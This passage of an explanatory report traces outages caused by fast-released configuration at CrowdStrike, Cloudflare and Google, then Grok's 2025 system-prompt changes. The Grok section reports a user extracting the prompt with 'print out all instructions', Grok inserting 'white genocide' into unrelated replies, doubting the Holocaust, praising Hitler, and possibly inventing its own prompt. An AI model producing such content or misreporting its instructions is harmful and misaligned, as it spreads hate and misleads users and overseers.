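| 1 hour | 85,000 | 3 hours | 1.4 |
| 2 hours | 8,500 | 6 hours | 2.8 |

With a 15-minute wait between rings, the file reaches the last ring after 45 minutes, well before anyone withdraws it, so staging achieves very little. The time needed to notice a fault therefore matters as much as the size of the first ring. That time might be longer than 78 minutes when only a few thousand machines have crashed and no one else has a problem to report, but automatic monitoring could make it much shorter.

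heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* pointed out that when customers delay updates, the sensor recognises the newest attack patterns late. In the table, a two-hour wait between rings leaves the last machines without a new rule for six hours.

A rough calculation gives some idea of whether staging is worth the delay. Suppose the old process would have crashed 8.5 million machines once every ten years, a rate that fits its record before 2024, and that staging limits each such crash to 1 percent of those machines. Staging then prevents about 840,000 machine crashes a year on average, or roughly 210 for each of about 4,000 updates. On these assumptions, staging is worthwhile unless delaying an average update lets intruders do as much harm as 210 crashes would.

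Delaying a rule that only gathers data does almost no harm. But delaying one that blocks an attack already spreading between companies could do far more harm than 210 crashes, especially as a break-in is often worse than a crash. The average supports staging as the normal practice, but it does not show that every rule should wait equally long.

### What CrowdStrike reported a year later

CrowdStrike's *One Year Later*, published on 14 July 2025, describes a new Content Distribution System that releases content automatically in rings. "Golden signals", engineers' term for a few measurements that show whether a system is healthy, guide the rollout, but CrowdStrike does not list the ones it uses. The company says the system extends the testing principles used for its core software "to every content release", so the new policy does not appear to exempt urgent rules.

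Customers can now set separate schedules for groups of machines, such as test systems, office workstations and critical servers. They can also lock machines to a particular content version, which CrowdStrike calls content pinning. A dashboard shows how far each release has progressed and when a given machine last received an update. When it introduced the changes, CrowdStrike said that after the outage "customers wanted even more control" over configuration updates, although they had none before it.

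The company also enabled the sensor to recover by itself. On Windows and macOS, the sensor detects when a machine is crashing repeatedly and automatically puts it into safe mode. If this works as described, it could have spared technicians much of their work in July 2024.

*One Year Later* mostly lists what CrowdStrike built. It does not report how long an update stays in each ring, how many faulty updates the early rings have stopped, or how many customers delay or pin their content. A year without another mass crash would not have proved much either, because the old process had gone a decade without one.

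How useful the early rings are also depends on which machines are in them. Meyers recommended early access for test systems, but these often run less software than the machines people work on, and may run it differently. McAfee approved its faulty file in 2010 after testing it on machines that no longer resembled its customers'. To reduce this risk, CrowdStrike opened a laboratory that tests thousands of combinations of operating systems, hardware and other companies' programs. It was also planning tests that imitate particular customers' setups.

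### Microsoft's requirements for security vendors

Microsoft could put pressure on the whole industry because security vendors depend on its cooperation to work well on Windows. In September 2024 it brought vendors and government officials together to discuss the outage, and it later tightened the terms of the Microsoft Virus Initiative (MVI), its partnership programme for security vendors. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) sets out the main requirements of MVI 3.0. Members must test how they respond to incidents and follow safe deployment practices for updates to Windows machines. "Security product updates must be gradual", use deployment rings and include monitoring. CrowdStrike's Alex Ionescu stated in the same announcement that the company had met all the new standards.

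David Weston, the Microsoft executive responsible for operating system security, said in CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*: "If you can’t meet the resiliency requirements, you can’t be a partner". A vendor that is not a partner loses access to the systems Microsoft provides to members. Weston also told CRN that rings guard against "false assumptions" about hardware, location and other factors, a concern that bears on the choice of test machines.

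It is less clear whether the rule covers content. "Security product updates" is broad enough to include a file of detection rules, and a reader who remembered July 2024 would expect it to, but that sentence of the announcement mentions neither content nor drivers. The detailed requirements do not seem to be public. Under a version of Microsoft's entry criteria from about 2024, applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement and "meet all program requirements", but the criteria do not list those requirements.

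Microsoft, also a security vendor, stages its content updates. Its *Use safe deployment practices to safeguard and manage your environment* describes a monthly track for Defender for Endpoint's software and drivers and a daily track for its detection logic. Microsoft tries the daily updates on its own devices, then sends them to early-access customers, and then releases them gradually. It moves them faster than the monthly updates because it considers the full process impossible at that frequency. To compensate, it keeps daily updates out of the kernel, so that a bad one is less likely to crash the machine.

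Like CrowdStrike before the outage, Microsoft still puts content through a quicker process than code, but it is more careful to limit the damage that process can do.

Total Defense, a smaller antivirus company, also says that its safe deployment practices cover detection updates ("signature releases") and that it deploys in controlled phases.

Gen, the company behind Norton, Avast and Avira, describes an arrangement closer to CrowdStrike's old one. For the Avira security components it supplies to other companies, Gen releases services and drivers in steps and watches for problems before each new step. It sends out detection logic several times a day, considers it "low risk", and has "no partial rollout steps" for it because the updates are so frequent. Gen can still monitor these updates and roll them back. Updates that configure product features or switch them on and off do go out in phases,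 sometimes all within one day. Gen's document shows that the exemption persisted at another large vendor, and it lends some support to Meyers's remark about industry standards. It does not mention MVI, so it is not evidence that Microsoft accepts the exemption.

WatchGuard, another security vendor, wrote *Microsoft AMDR* specifically to show that it complies with MVI. The document describes in detail how the company tests product packages and releases them through four channels, from internal testing to general distribution. It mentions signature files only in a passage on tampering, which explains that WatchGuard checks them before use. The company may well release signature files in stages too, but it evidently thought it could make its case to Microsoft without saying so.

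The wording of Microsoft's rule therefore probably includes content, but nothing public confirms that Microsoft enforces it that way. Its rules for drivers are clearer but do less to control content. Petri's *Ignite 2025* (2025) reported that Microsoft was raising the certification requirements for signing drivers. Stricter certification might have exposed the missing bounds check in CrowdStrike's driver, but it cannot assess content that the vendor writes after the driver is certified.

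Microsoft's other remedy is to make kernel drivers less necessary. It gave vendors a private preview of its Windows endpoint security platform in 2025 and made it generally available for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. According to Microsoft's *What's next*, security products can use the platform from user mode to monitor files, processes and the registry (where Windows keeps its settings), and to block activity they flag as harmful. Windows itself handles the work that requires deep access. If a product or "protection rule" causes trouble during start-up, recovery mechanisms are supposed to restore the system.

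Under this design, a faulty rule would normally crash the security program but leave the rest of the machine running. That protects customers from system crashes even if the vendor never reviews its content properly, but it doesn't prevent other harm from bad content. In 2010, McAfee's software disabled Windows XP machines by blocking a program that Windows needed, and a security product that can block programs can do the same from user mode.

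CrowdStrike is not about to leave the kernel. Microsoft lists CrowdStrike's Falcon as adopting the platform in the first quarter of 2027, but Ionescu described the platform as a way to "augment the kernel-level protection" that customers already have, and vendors do not have to use it. Content updates will therefore probably keep reaching sensors that run partly in the kernel for some time, and the safety of those updates will depend on how each vendor releases them.

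### Delta's suit and the meaning of "update"

William Timmons, a congressman from South Carolina, told Meyers at the hearing that such an outage would probably not happen again, mainly because of the prospect of paying damages. He asked how CrowdStrike meant to compensate the people it had harmed. Meyers talked about restoring systems and rebuilding trust but did not mention money.

Delta Air Lines' lawsuit is the largest test of that theory. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, disrupting travel for 1.4 million passengers. It estimates that lost revenue and extra costs came to $550 million, partly offset by $50 million saved on fuel. Parametrix's model put the combined direct losses of all six Fortune 500 airlines at about $860 million, so either the model's estimate was too low or Delta did much worse than its competitors.

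Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024 in the Superior Court of Fulton County, Georgia. Delta says it had declined automatic updates from CrowdStrike, but the July file reached its computers anyway. This happened because the settings that let customers hold back a new sensor version did not apply to content. The suit therefore raises the question of whether refusing updates also means refusing content.

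Delta's position follows the ordinary meaning of "update". A company that turns off updates expects the vendor to stop changing how the software behaves, and the July file changed that behaviour enough to crash the machine. CrowdStrike argues that its subscription agreement with Delta authorised it to access and update the airline's systems, according to ch-aviation. This argument also has some merit, because customers buy Falcon largely for its knowledge of new attacks, and a sensor that received no new rules would soon fall behind. Much will depend on the contract's wording and on what CrowdStrike told Delta about its settings.

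On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled on CrowdStrike's request to dismiss Delta's lawsuit. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. She decided which claims Delta could try to prove but did not decide whether CrowdStrike was liable.

She allowed the claim of gross negligence, which in Georgia means a failure to take even slight care. Gizmodo quoted her reasoning that, on Delta's account, CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update "on one computer before its deployment". CrowdStrike's own root cause analysis makes that allegation easy to believe, since almost any Windows machine with a recent sensor would have crashed. But Delta has to show more than a bad omission, and CrowdStrike can argue that its validator, stress test and long record of successful updates amounted to at least slight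 care.

The judge also let Delta's claim of **computer trespass**, meaning unauthorised use of someone else's computer, proceed. Delta alleges that CrowdStrike falsely promised not to put an "unauthorized back door" into Delta's systems, and that the July file arrived through one. According to ch-aviation, Delta also alleges that CrowdStrike secretly changed how it delivered updates to avoid regulatory scrutiny.

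The trespass claim looks harder to prove than negligence because Georgia's statute requires the person using the computer to know that the use is unauthorised. CrowdStrike had sent content to all its customers in this way for more than a decade and seems to have regarded it as a normal part of the service. Delta would have a stronger case if it could show that CrowdStrike knew what customers believed their update settings covered and did not correct them.

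Ellerbe narrowed the fraud claim, barring Delta from basing it on anything CrowdStrike said before 30 June 2022, the date of the companies' agreement. Delta had already withdrawn its claims under product liability law and Georgia's Fair Business Practices Act. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* presented the ruling as a defeat for the airline, while Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reported that Delta could pursue "much of its lawsuit". Reuters' summary is better, because the surviving claims include gross negligence, on which most of the money probably depends.

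CrowdStrike maintains that this is a contract dispute, and that Georgia law does not let Delta recover its business losses by suing for negligence or trespass instead. The contract limits what CrowdStrike has to pay. Its lawyer, Michael Carlinsky, said after the ruling that the court would either find no merit in Delta's case or limit damages to a few million dollars, 2LT reported. A few million dollars would be about 1 percent of Delta's claimed loss, or less. Georgia courts generally do not let such contract limits protect a company from liability for gross negligence, so Delta needs to prove gross negligence.

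Delta will have to rely mainly on what CrowdStrike knew and promised before 19 July 2024, rather than on its later reforms. CrowdStrike now lets customers refuse content, and Meyers told Congress that the company treats content as code. But Georgia courts, like most in the United States, generally do not accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier negligence, because doing so would discourage companies from making them.

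The ruling allowed the case to proceed to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. As of December 2026, the suit appears to be still open, with no verdict or settlement reported.

### Investors, regulators and insurers

Shareholders also sued CrowdStrike, arguing that it had misled them about how it tested its software. A court dismissed their suit.

The US Department of Transportation investigated Delta, not CrowdStrike, to find out why the airline had taken longer to recover than its competitors. It also looked into complaints about long waits for help and children stranded alone at airports, as Fortune (2024) reported. CrowdStrike has used the slow recovery in its defence. It said its chief executive, George Kurtz, had personally offered Delta help and received no answer, while Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said CrowdStrike had offered little beyond free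 advice. The department closed its investigation in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Delta still faced a passenger class action over refunds, which another judge had allowed to proceed.

At the hearing, Eric Swalwell raised the possibility of an inquiry by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that had examined an earlier breach at Microsoft. Meyers promised that CrowdStrike would cooperate. The board had not published a review of the outage when the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

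United Airlines, whose cyber insurance was split among several insurers, is in dispute with one of them, Homesite. United says the others paid their shares of its claim for the outage but Homesite refused to pay $5 million, according to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026). Homesite has asked a federal court in Illinois to rule that it owes nothing. It argues that third parties have already compensated United in full, as Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reported, and that paying more would compensate the airline twice. The dispute concerns how much of United's loss remains unpaid, so it is unlikely to settle anything about how CrowdStrike released the file.

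## 2019 to 2026: the same exemption at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's history supports Adam Meyers's remark that treating content as code was not an industry standard. In 2025, six years after a faulty firewall rule took its network down, the company still released software in stages but sent configuration to the whole network at once.

Cloudflare has servers in hundreds of cities that sit between its customers' websites and their visitors. When someone opens a page, a program called the core proxy, on a nearby server, checks the request for attacks, applies the customer's settings and passes it on. If the proxy fails, visitors see an error page even if the website's own servers are working.

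After the first of these outages, John Graham-Cumming, then Cloudflare's chief technology officer, described the company's two release paths in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019). New software went first to a location used only by Cloudflare employees, then to one with a small number of non-paying customers, then to three "canary" locations with both paying and non-paying customers, and finally to the world. This took hours or days. Configuration went through Quicksilver, a database that copies each change to every server. In 2019 it handled about 350 changes a second, and 99 percent of them reached every machine within 2.29 seconds.

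### July 2019: a firewall rule

At 13:42 UTC on 2 July 2019, Cloudflare released a new rule for its web application firewall, which blocks malicious requests. Part of the rule's regular expression amounted to `.*.*=.*`, which means any text, then any text again, then an equals sign, then any text. The firewall matched such patterns by trial and error. It matched the first `.*` to all the text, which left nothing for the rest of the pattern, then shortened that match by one character and tried again.

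Graham-Cumming counted 23 steps to match "x=x" with this simplified pattern, 33 for "x=xx", 45 for "x=xxx", and 555 for a string with 20 x's after the equals sign. These counts fit the formula n² + 7n + 15 exactly, where n is the number of x's after the sign, so a thousand x's would take about a million steps. On real traffic, the rule used nearly all the processor capacity Cloudflare had for handling requests. The network lost about 80 percent of its traffic. Engineers switched off the firewall worldwide at 14:07, and traffic was back to normal two minutes later.

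They could have done this sooner if they had been able to log in. Cloudflare protected its internal control panel with its own products, which were down, and few people had practised bypassing them.

Cloudflare's written procedure allowed firewall rules to be released worldwide immediately. Like CrowdStrike, Cloudflare wanted speed because customers need protection while they repair vulnerable software. In May 2019, it had used this procedure to block attacks on a serious flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint. But the July rule, like CrowdStrike's 2024 update, was not a response to an emergency. Cloudflare had set the rule to "simulate", to run on real traffic without blocking anything while engineers measured its accuracy.

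Before release, Cloudflare had tested whether the rule blocked the right requests, but not how much processing it needed. A safeguard against expressions that used too much processing would have helped, but engineers had removed it by mistake weeks earlier while rewriting part of the firewall. So, as at CrowdStrike, a mistake in the code had already passed through the stricter release path.

Afterwards, Cloudflare promised to release firewall rules in stages, as it did other software, while keeping the ability to release them globally during an active attack. This sensibly limited the exemption to changes that needed to go out quickly. But the promise covered only firewall rules, and Quicksilver also distributed many other kinds of configuration.

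### 18 November 2025: a file that doubled in size

Cloudflare's Bot Management product uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each request comes from a person or a program. Customers use the resulting score to decide which bots to block. The model uses about 60 traits of a request, called features, and reads the list of them from a configuration file. In November 2025 a program rebuilt this file every five minutes by querying a database, then sent it to every server.

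On the day of the outage, Cloudflare (2025) published an account tracing it to a change in database permissions at 11:05 UTC. The database held its underlying tables in "r0" and provided a combined view of the data in "default". Users could already read both, but a request for a list of columns returned only those in "default". The change, part of work to improve security and reliability, made the columns in "r0" visible too.

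The program that built the feature file queried the names and types of all columns in one table without specifying the database. A small example with two invented features shows the result.

| Database | Column | Returned before 11:05 | Returned after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| default | feature_a | Yes | Yes |
| default | feature_b | Yes | Yes |
| r0 | feature_a | No | Yes |
| r0 | feature_b | No | Yes |

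The program now received each name twice and wrote the duplicates into the file as extra features. Cloudflare's proxy reserved memory for at most 200 features, and the new file exceeded that limit. (Doubling 60 gives only 120. Cloudflare wrote that the number of rows "more than" doubled, but did not explain how it passed 200.)

The proxy checked the limit, which CrowdStrike's sensor had not done with its list of 20 values. But the programmer had handled the result with `unwrap`, an instruction in the Rust language that stops the running code if an operation has failed. The proxy therefore stopped and returned errors to visitors.

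Cloudflare was also moving customers from an old version of the proxy to a new one, and both failed. The new version returned errors. The old one kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots also blocked many real people. Monitoring that counted only errors would not have detected the old version's failure.

Customers saw the first errors at 11:28. An automated test detected a problem three minutes later, but engineers did not stop the program from sending out new files until 14:24. They replaced the bad file with an older one, and most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30. The remaining services recovered by 17:06. During the outage, many people could not log in to company systems protected by Cloudflare Access. Most customers also could not log in to the Cloudflare dashboard to change their settings, because its login page relied on another Cloudflare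 product that had failed. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

### Configuration that nobody edited

A program generated the feature file that caused the November outage, and no person edited it. Rules limiting who may edit configuration, or requiring a colleague to approve each edit, would therefore not have applied. The program made 288 versions a day, too many for anyone to read.

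A person did make the change to the database permissions, and Cloudflare could have reviewed it more carefully. But to catch the problem, a reviewer would have had to know that another product's program relied on seeing only one of the two databases. The change itself was correct and gave users accurate information about the tables they could already read.

Cloudflare was introducing the new permissions gradually, one part of the database cluster at a time. This did not protect the network, because each new feature file still went to the whole network at once. If a tenth of the cluster had the new permissions and the query was equally likely to run on any part, the whole network would receive a bad file about one time in ten. Staging the files instead would have limited a bad one to a small part of the network until somebody noticed.

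The gradual change also made the fault harder to find. Good and bad files alternated, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected a large attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosted, happened to go down at the same time.

Checks on the file itself would have been the most useful. The program could have rejected duplicate rows before sending the file, or the proxy could have refused a file with too many features and kept the previous one. Cloudflare's first remedy that day was to check the configuration files its own programs generated as strictly as user input.

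Cloudflare considered it critical to send out the file frequently and fast because bots change their behaviour quickly. But a month later it acknowledged that if the proxy had fallen back on safe defaults, the worst result would have been losing the model's real-time fine-tuning. Waiting an hour for a new file would probably have done little harm on most days.

### 5 December 2025: switching off a test tool

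Less than three weeks later, Cloudflare was protecting customers from a vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. The React team had given it the maximum severity score of 10 (TechInformed, 2025). Cloudflare's firewall needed to inspect larger requests, so engineers began raising the amount of data it could hold in memory for each request from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They released this change gradually.

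During the rollout they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules did not support the larger size. Nobody needed the tool then, and it had no effect on customers' traffic, so they switched it off. Cloudflare (2025) explained later that day that this command went through the global configuration system, which had no gradual rollout and reached every server within seconds.

Engineers used a killswitch, which quickly disables a rule that is causing trouble, to turn off the tool. They followed the standard procedure, but nobody had ever used the killswitch on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The old version of the proxy skipped the rule, as intended, but then tried to read the results the rule would have produced, and returned an error because there were none. The bug had been in the code for many years.

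The outage began at 08:47 UTC and ended at 09:12, after engineers reversed the change. It affected customers who were still on the old proxy and used Cloudflare's standard set of firewall rules. These customers accounted for about 28 percent of the web traffic Cloudflare handled. The new proxy did not have this fault.

Cloudflare released the urgent protection against attackers in stages but sent the command to switch off an unneeded tool everywhere at once. As at CrowdStrike, the release path depended on the technical form of a change, and here the less urgent change went out faster.

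Cloudflare was already reviewing the global configuration system because of the November outage, but had not finished the new controls. It stopped all changes to its network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them.

### Treating configuration as code

On 19 December Cloudflare announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small", which took priority over all its other work. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) admits that the company had not applied its software release method to configuration. It also concedes that sending changes to the whole network almost instantly was useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

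Under the software method, called health-mediated deployment, each team decides in advance which measurements will show that a release is working, how fast to widen it and what to do if it fails. Employees receive the change first, then free users, then growing shares of other customers. If the measurements get worse at any step, the system automatically restores the old version. Cloudflare planned to extend this method to configuration on all production systems by the end of March 2026.

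Cloudflare declared the programme complete on 1 May. The main new tool, Snapstone, bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it gradually, with monitoring and automatic rollback. Cloudflare wrote that teams could already release configuration this way, but it took so much effort that few did it consistently. Snapstone can handle a data file like the one in November or a simple on-off setting like the one in December. It therefore applies to machine-generated configuration whether or not anyone has looked at the contents.

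Cloudflare also changed what happens when a bad file gets through. If a service cannot read a new configuration, it is supposed to keep using the last good one, which Cloudflare calls "fail stale". If no good version is available, the service either lets traffic through with reduced protection ("fail open") or blocks it ("fail closed"), depending on what its engineers chose in advance. Bot Management would fail open, because Cloudflare considers letting a request through without a bot score better than making a website unavailable.

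Keeping the last good file would have prevented the November outage even without staging, but not the one in December. The December command was valid, and the proxy read it correctly before failing in a later step. Staging would have limited the damage in both cases.

Cloudflare's engineers had trouble reaching their own tools in 2025, as in 2019, so the company created backup ways to log in to 18 important services. More than 200 staff practised using them on 7 April 2026. Cloudflare also wrote mandatory coding rules, one of which bans `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and now uses AI to check all code against them. It claims these rules would have stopped both outages before the faulty code was released. This is plausible for the November outage. The faulty line behind the December outage was written many years earlier, so the rules would have stopped it only if they had existed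 then or if Cloudflare had searched its old code for similar mistakes.

### What can still go out at once

Cloudflare announced in May that "in most cases" its internal configuration changes no longer reach the network instantly. The stronger commitment, to use health-mediated deployment for all configuration, covers products that run on its network and handle customers' traffic.

Customers' own settings are probably still exempt. In December 2025, customers' new security rules and address records reached 90 percent of servers within seconds, and the May announcement covers only Cloudflare's internal changes. The exemption makes sense because customers want to fix their own sites quickly, and a bad setting normally harms only the customer who chose it. But the settings run on shared software, so the first customer to use an unusual combination could trigger a hidden fault that affects others.

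Cloudflare has not said publicly whether it kept the emergency release option it promised for firewall rules in 2019, or who may order such a release. A security company very likely has this option, and the phrase "in most cases" allows for it.

Some internal configuration may also remain outside Snapstone because nobody has recognised it as dangerous. Cloudflare began by identifying high-risk types of configuration, and teams add others when a review or an incident reveals a problem. This gap is much smaller than the old exemption, but the file that caused the November outage had worked for a long time, and few people would have thought it risky.

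### Outages during and after the reform

Cloudflare had two more configuration problems while it was still working on the programme. On 22 January 2026, an error in an automated routing policy caused a router in Miami to announce some internet routes that it should have kept private, according to Cloudflare's post-mortem.

The more serious outage came on 20 February and affected customers who bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare. Staff had been removing these addresses by hand when customers asked, and as part of Fail Small, engineers wrote a task to automate this. Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that the task was meant to request only the addresses awaiting deletion, but it left the filter's value blank. The system ignored the empty filter and returned every customer's addresses, and the task began deleting them.

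The task withdrew about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Restoring them all took until 23:03 UTC, just over five hours after the first failures on Cloudflare's timeline, although its summary gives a duration an hour longer. The rest were not withdrawn because the task worked through the list gradually, in effect an accidental staged rollout, but without the automatic monitoring that should have halted it. Changes to the address database still reached the network immediately, and the planned system for staging and reversing them was not yet in use.

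*Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026), a Surfing Complexity post by the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein, observes that a system intended to improve reliability contributed to the incident. Cloudflare was right to want to replace a risky manual job, but an automated task can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. It therefore needs a limit on how much it can change at once, which Cloudflare promised to add.

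No later outage at Cloudflare has been publicly traced to configuration. *Widespread outage hits X, Reddit, Teams, Cloudflare and other services* (Combs, 2026) reports that Cloudflare was investigating a cut fibre-optic cable on 22 June 2026, when X, Reddit and other services had problems. A partial outage at 20 locations began on 6 November, but the notice on the outages.live page *Cloudflare* (2026) gives no cause.

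The absence of another worldwide failure is weak evidence that the reform worked, since Cloudflare had gone more than six years without one before November 2025. Its record of smaller outages is more encouraging. A list of outage posts on Cloudflare's blog includes six failures of the company's own services between June 2025 and February 2026, and none in the following eight months. But the list omits the January routing error, and not all six failures began with configuration. The eight months without a listed failure also began more than two months before Cloudflare declared the work complete.

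### Google Cloud, 12 June 2025

Google had a similar outage five months before Cloudflare's, in a system unrelated to detecting attacks. Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check each request from a customer's software, for example to see whether the customer is within its quota. Google runs separate copies in each region so that a fault in one should not affect the others.

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full incident report. On 29 May Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control and released the code region by region. The new code did not run during the rollout because no policy used it yet. On 12 June a policy that did was added, with some fields accidentally left blank. Google copied the policy to every region within seconds. Each copy of Service Control tried to read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed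 again.

Google, like CrowdStrike with sensor 7.11, had tested the new code during the staged rollout only while it was inactive. A feature flag, which turns on new code in one place at a time, could have prevented the outage. Google's engineers normally used such flags but had not added one here.

Google (2025) had earlier blamed an "invalid automated quota update", which suggests that a program produced the faulty policy, as happened at Cloudflare in November. The full report does not say who or what created the policy.

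Google found the cause within ten minutes and had disabled the new check everywhere within 40 minutes, but its large Iowa region took up to two hours and 40 minutes to recover. So many copies of Service Control restarted there at once that they overloaded the database they depended on. The outage disrupted Gmail, Google Meet and dozens of cloud products, including the service through which companies use Google's Gemini AI models.

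Google's reason for its fast path differed from those of the two security companies. Quotas apply worldwide, so a customer could exceed its limit if some regions had outdated information. Google nevertheless promised to copy such data in stages, with time to find problems, "regardless of the business need" for near-instant consistency.

Eight months later, on 27 February 2026, another configuration change at Google disrupted a service that filters unsafe content for all Gemini models. Google Cloud (2026) reported that the change led some requests to disrupt the filter and reduce its capacity. Business customers in several American regions and on the global service received errors for almost two hours, until engineers restored the earlier configuration. Google promised to make validation checkpoints mandatory in its rollouts, but it did not say how quickly the change had spread or whether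 it had considered letting requests through unfiltered. Cloudflare could let requests bypass its bot detector at little risk, but an AI company that let them bypass a safety classifier to keep its service running would remove a protection against harmful answers.

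## February to July 2025: changes to Grok's system prompt

When CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent out bad configuration, machines crashed or websites returned errors. At an AI company, a bad configuration change can leave the service running and alter only what it writes. This happened three times in 2025 to Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. People use Grok through its website and app, and on the social network X, where a bot replies publicly to anyone who tags @grok in a post.

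### February: sources critical of Musk and Trump

xAI released its Grok 3 model in mid-February. By 23 February, the instructions that Grok followed when it searched the web included the line "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A user found it by asking Grok who spread the most disinformation on X and telling it to "print out all instructions" it was following, eWeek reported. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reproduced screenshots that another user had shared.

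Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and head of engineering, confirmed the change. In a post quoted in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025), he said an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk had played no part. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out. The company did not say when the employee had added it, so nobody outside xAI knows how long it was live.

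Babuschkin thought the episode showed that "the system is working as it should", because xAI let users see Grok's prompts. This did help users find the line quickly, but they found it only after it had begun to affect answers. Nothing inside the company had stopped one person from adding it.

### 14 May: "white genocide" in unrelated replies

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone made what xAI called "an unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI said the change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic".

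The topic was "white genocide", the claim that white South Africans, particularly farmers, face an organised campaign of killing. Courts, journalists and human rights groups dispute it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that Grok brought it up when users asked about a wrestling match, what a baseball player had earned or how often HBO had renamed its streaming service. Another user got a reply about murdered farmers after asking about a picture of a dog. Aric Toler, a reporter at the New York Times, was the first to document the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it.

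The replies went on for "several hours", according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI restored the earlier prompt but did not say when. It made no public comment until late the next day, CNBC Africa reported.

xAI has not published the text that caused the replies. The only known version comes from Grok itself. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public*, a post by a group that forecasts the development of AI, quotes it with a warning that Grok may have made it up. In this version, Grok was to accept "white genocide" as real and reflect that view "even if the query is unrelated". That wording would explain the strange replies, but Grok also told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the idea. A chatbot can invent a plausible prompt as easily as it can invent other text.

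On 15 May, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggested that this could have been a side effect of the prompt change, because the reported instruction also called for scepticism about "mainstream narratives". xAI later blamed the unauthorised change too, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. If that is right, testing the new text only with questions about South Africa would have missed some of the harm.

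### July: old instructions from upstream code

Grok received two sets of new instructions in early July, and xAI published only one of them at the time. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI updated its public prompt over the weekend of 4 July. xAI told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. It also told Grok to assume that subjective views from the media were biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

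The second set of instructions arrived at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July. *Groks instructies* reproduces xAI's explanation that an update to "a code path upstream of the @grok bot" unexpectedly added a block of instructions that xAI had meant to stop using. That code ran earlier in the process and helped to assemble the text that the model read.

On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI noticed the problem that morning and switched off the bot on X at 3:13 PM, about 16 hours after the update. Staff then looked for the cause by ablation, which means removing parts of a system and checking how the results change. They blamed three instructions:

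- to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are "politically correct"
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engagement ahead of its other values and reinforce any hate speech already in a thread. The company deleted them, rebuilt the system and apologised.

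xAI's explanation does not discuss the published line about politically incorrect claims, which was also live on 8 July. The company removed that line the next day and added a similar one on 12 July, according to the edits listed by Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* links the antisemitic posts to the published line. xAI was in a better position to test the cause, but it did not release its results, and both sets of instructions may have contributed.

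The Neumann paper attributes the July posts to "unauthorized changes". This seems to be a mix-up with May, because in its July statement xAI did not accuse any employee of breaking the rules.

### Why a few lines can change every answer

A language model writes a reply one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word). At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible next token:

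P(next token | system prompt, user's message, reply so far; weights)

The weights stay fixed while people use the model, but the system prompt is part of the model's input. When a company edits the prompt, it changes that input in every new conversation.

Suppose a user asks whether tea or coffee is better, and the model has three candidates for its first word. It gives each word a score, raises *e* (about 2.718) to that score, and divides the result by the sum of all three results to get a probability. The company then adds "Prefer tea" to the system prompt. The scores below are invented.

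| First word | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 58% | 2 | 24% |
| Tea | 1 | 21% | 3 | 67% |
| Coffee | 1 | 21% | 1 | 9% |

The edit raises one score by two points, making "Tea" the most likely first word. Once generated, that word becomes part of the input for the next one, so the rest of the reply will probably favour tea as well. Developers strengthen this effect by training models to prioritise the system prompt over users' messages.

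A prompt line about one subject usually has little effect on answers about other subjects. The May instruction, as worded in Grok's replies, was unusual because it explicitly covered unrelated questions. The July instructions also applied widely, because they dealt with tone, which matters in any reply.

According to The Decoder, The New York Times tested how much Grok's system prompts affected its answers. Reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's developer interface, using system prompts that xAI had published at different times. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose with the 16 May prompt, but with the 6 July prompt it said the left was associated with more violent incidents.

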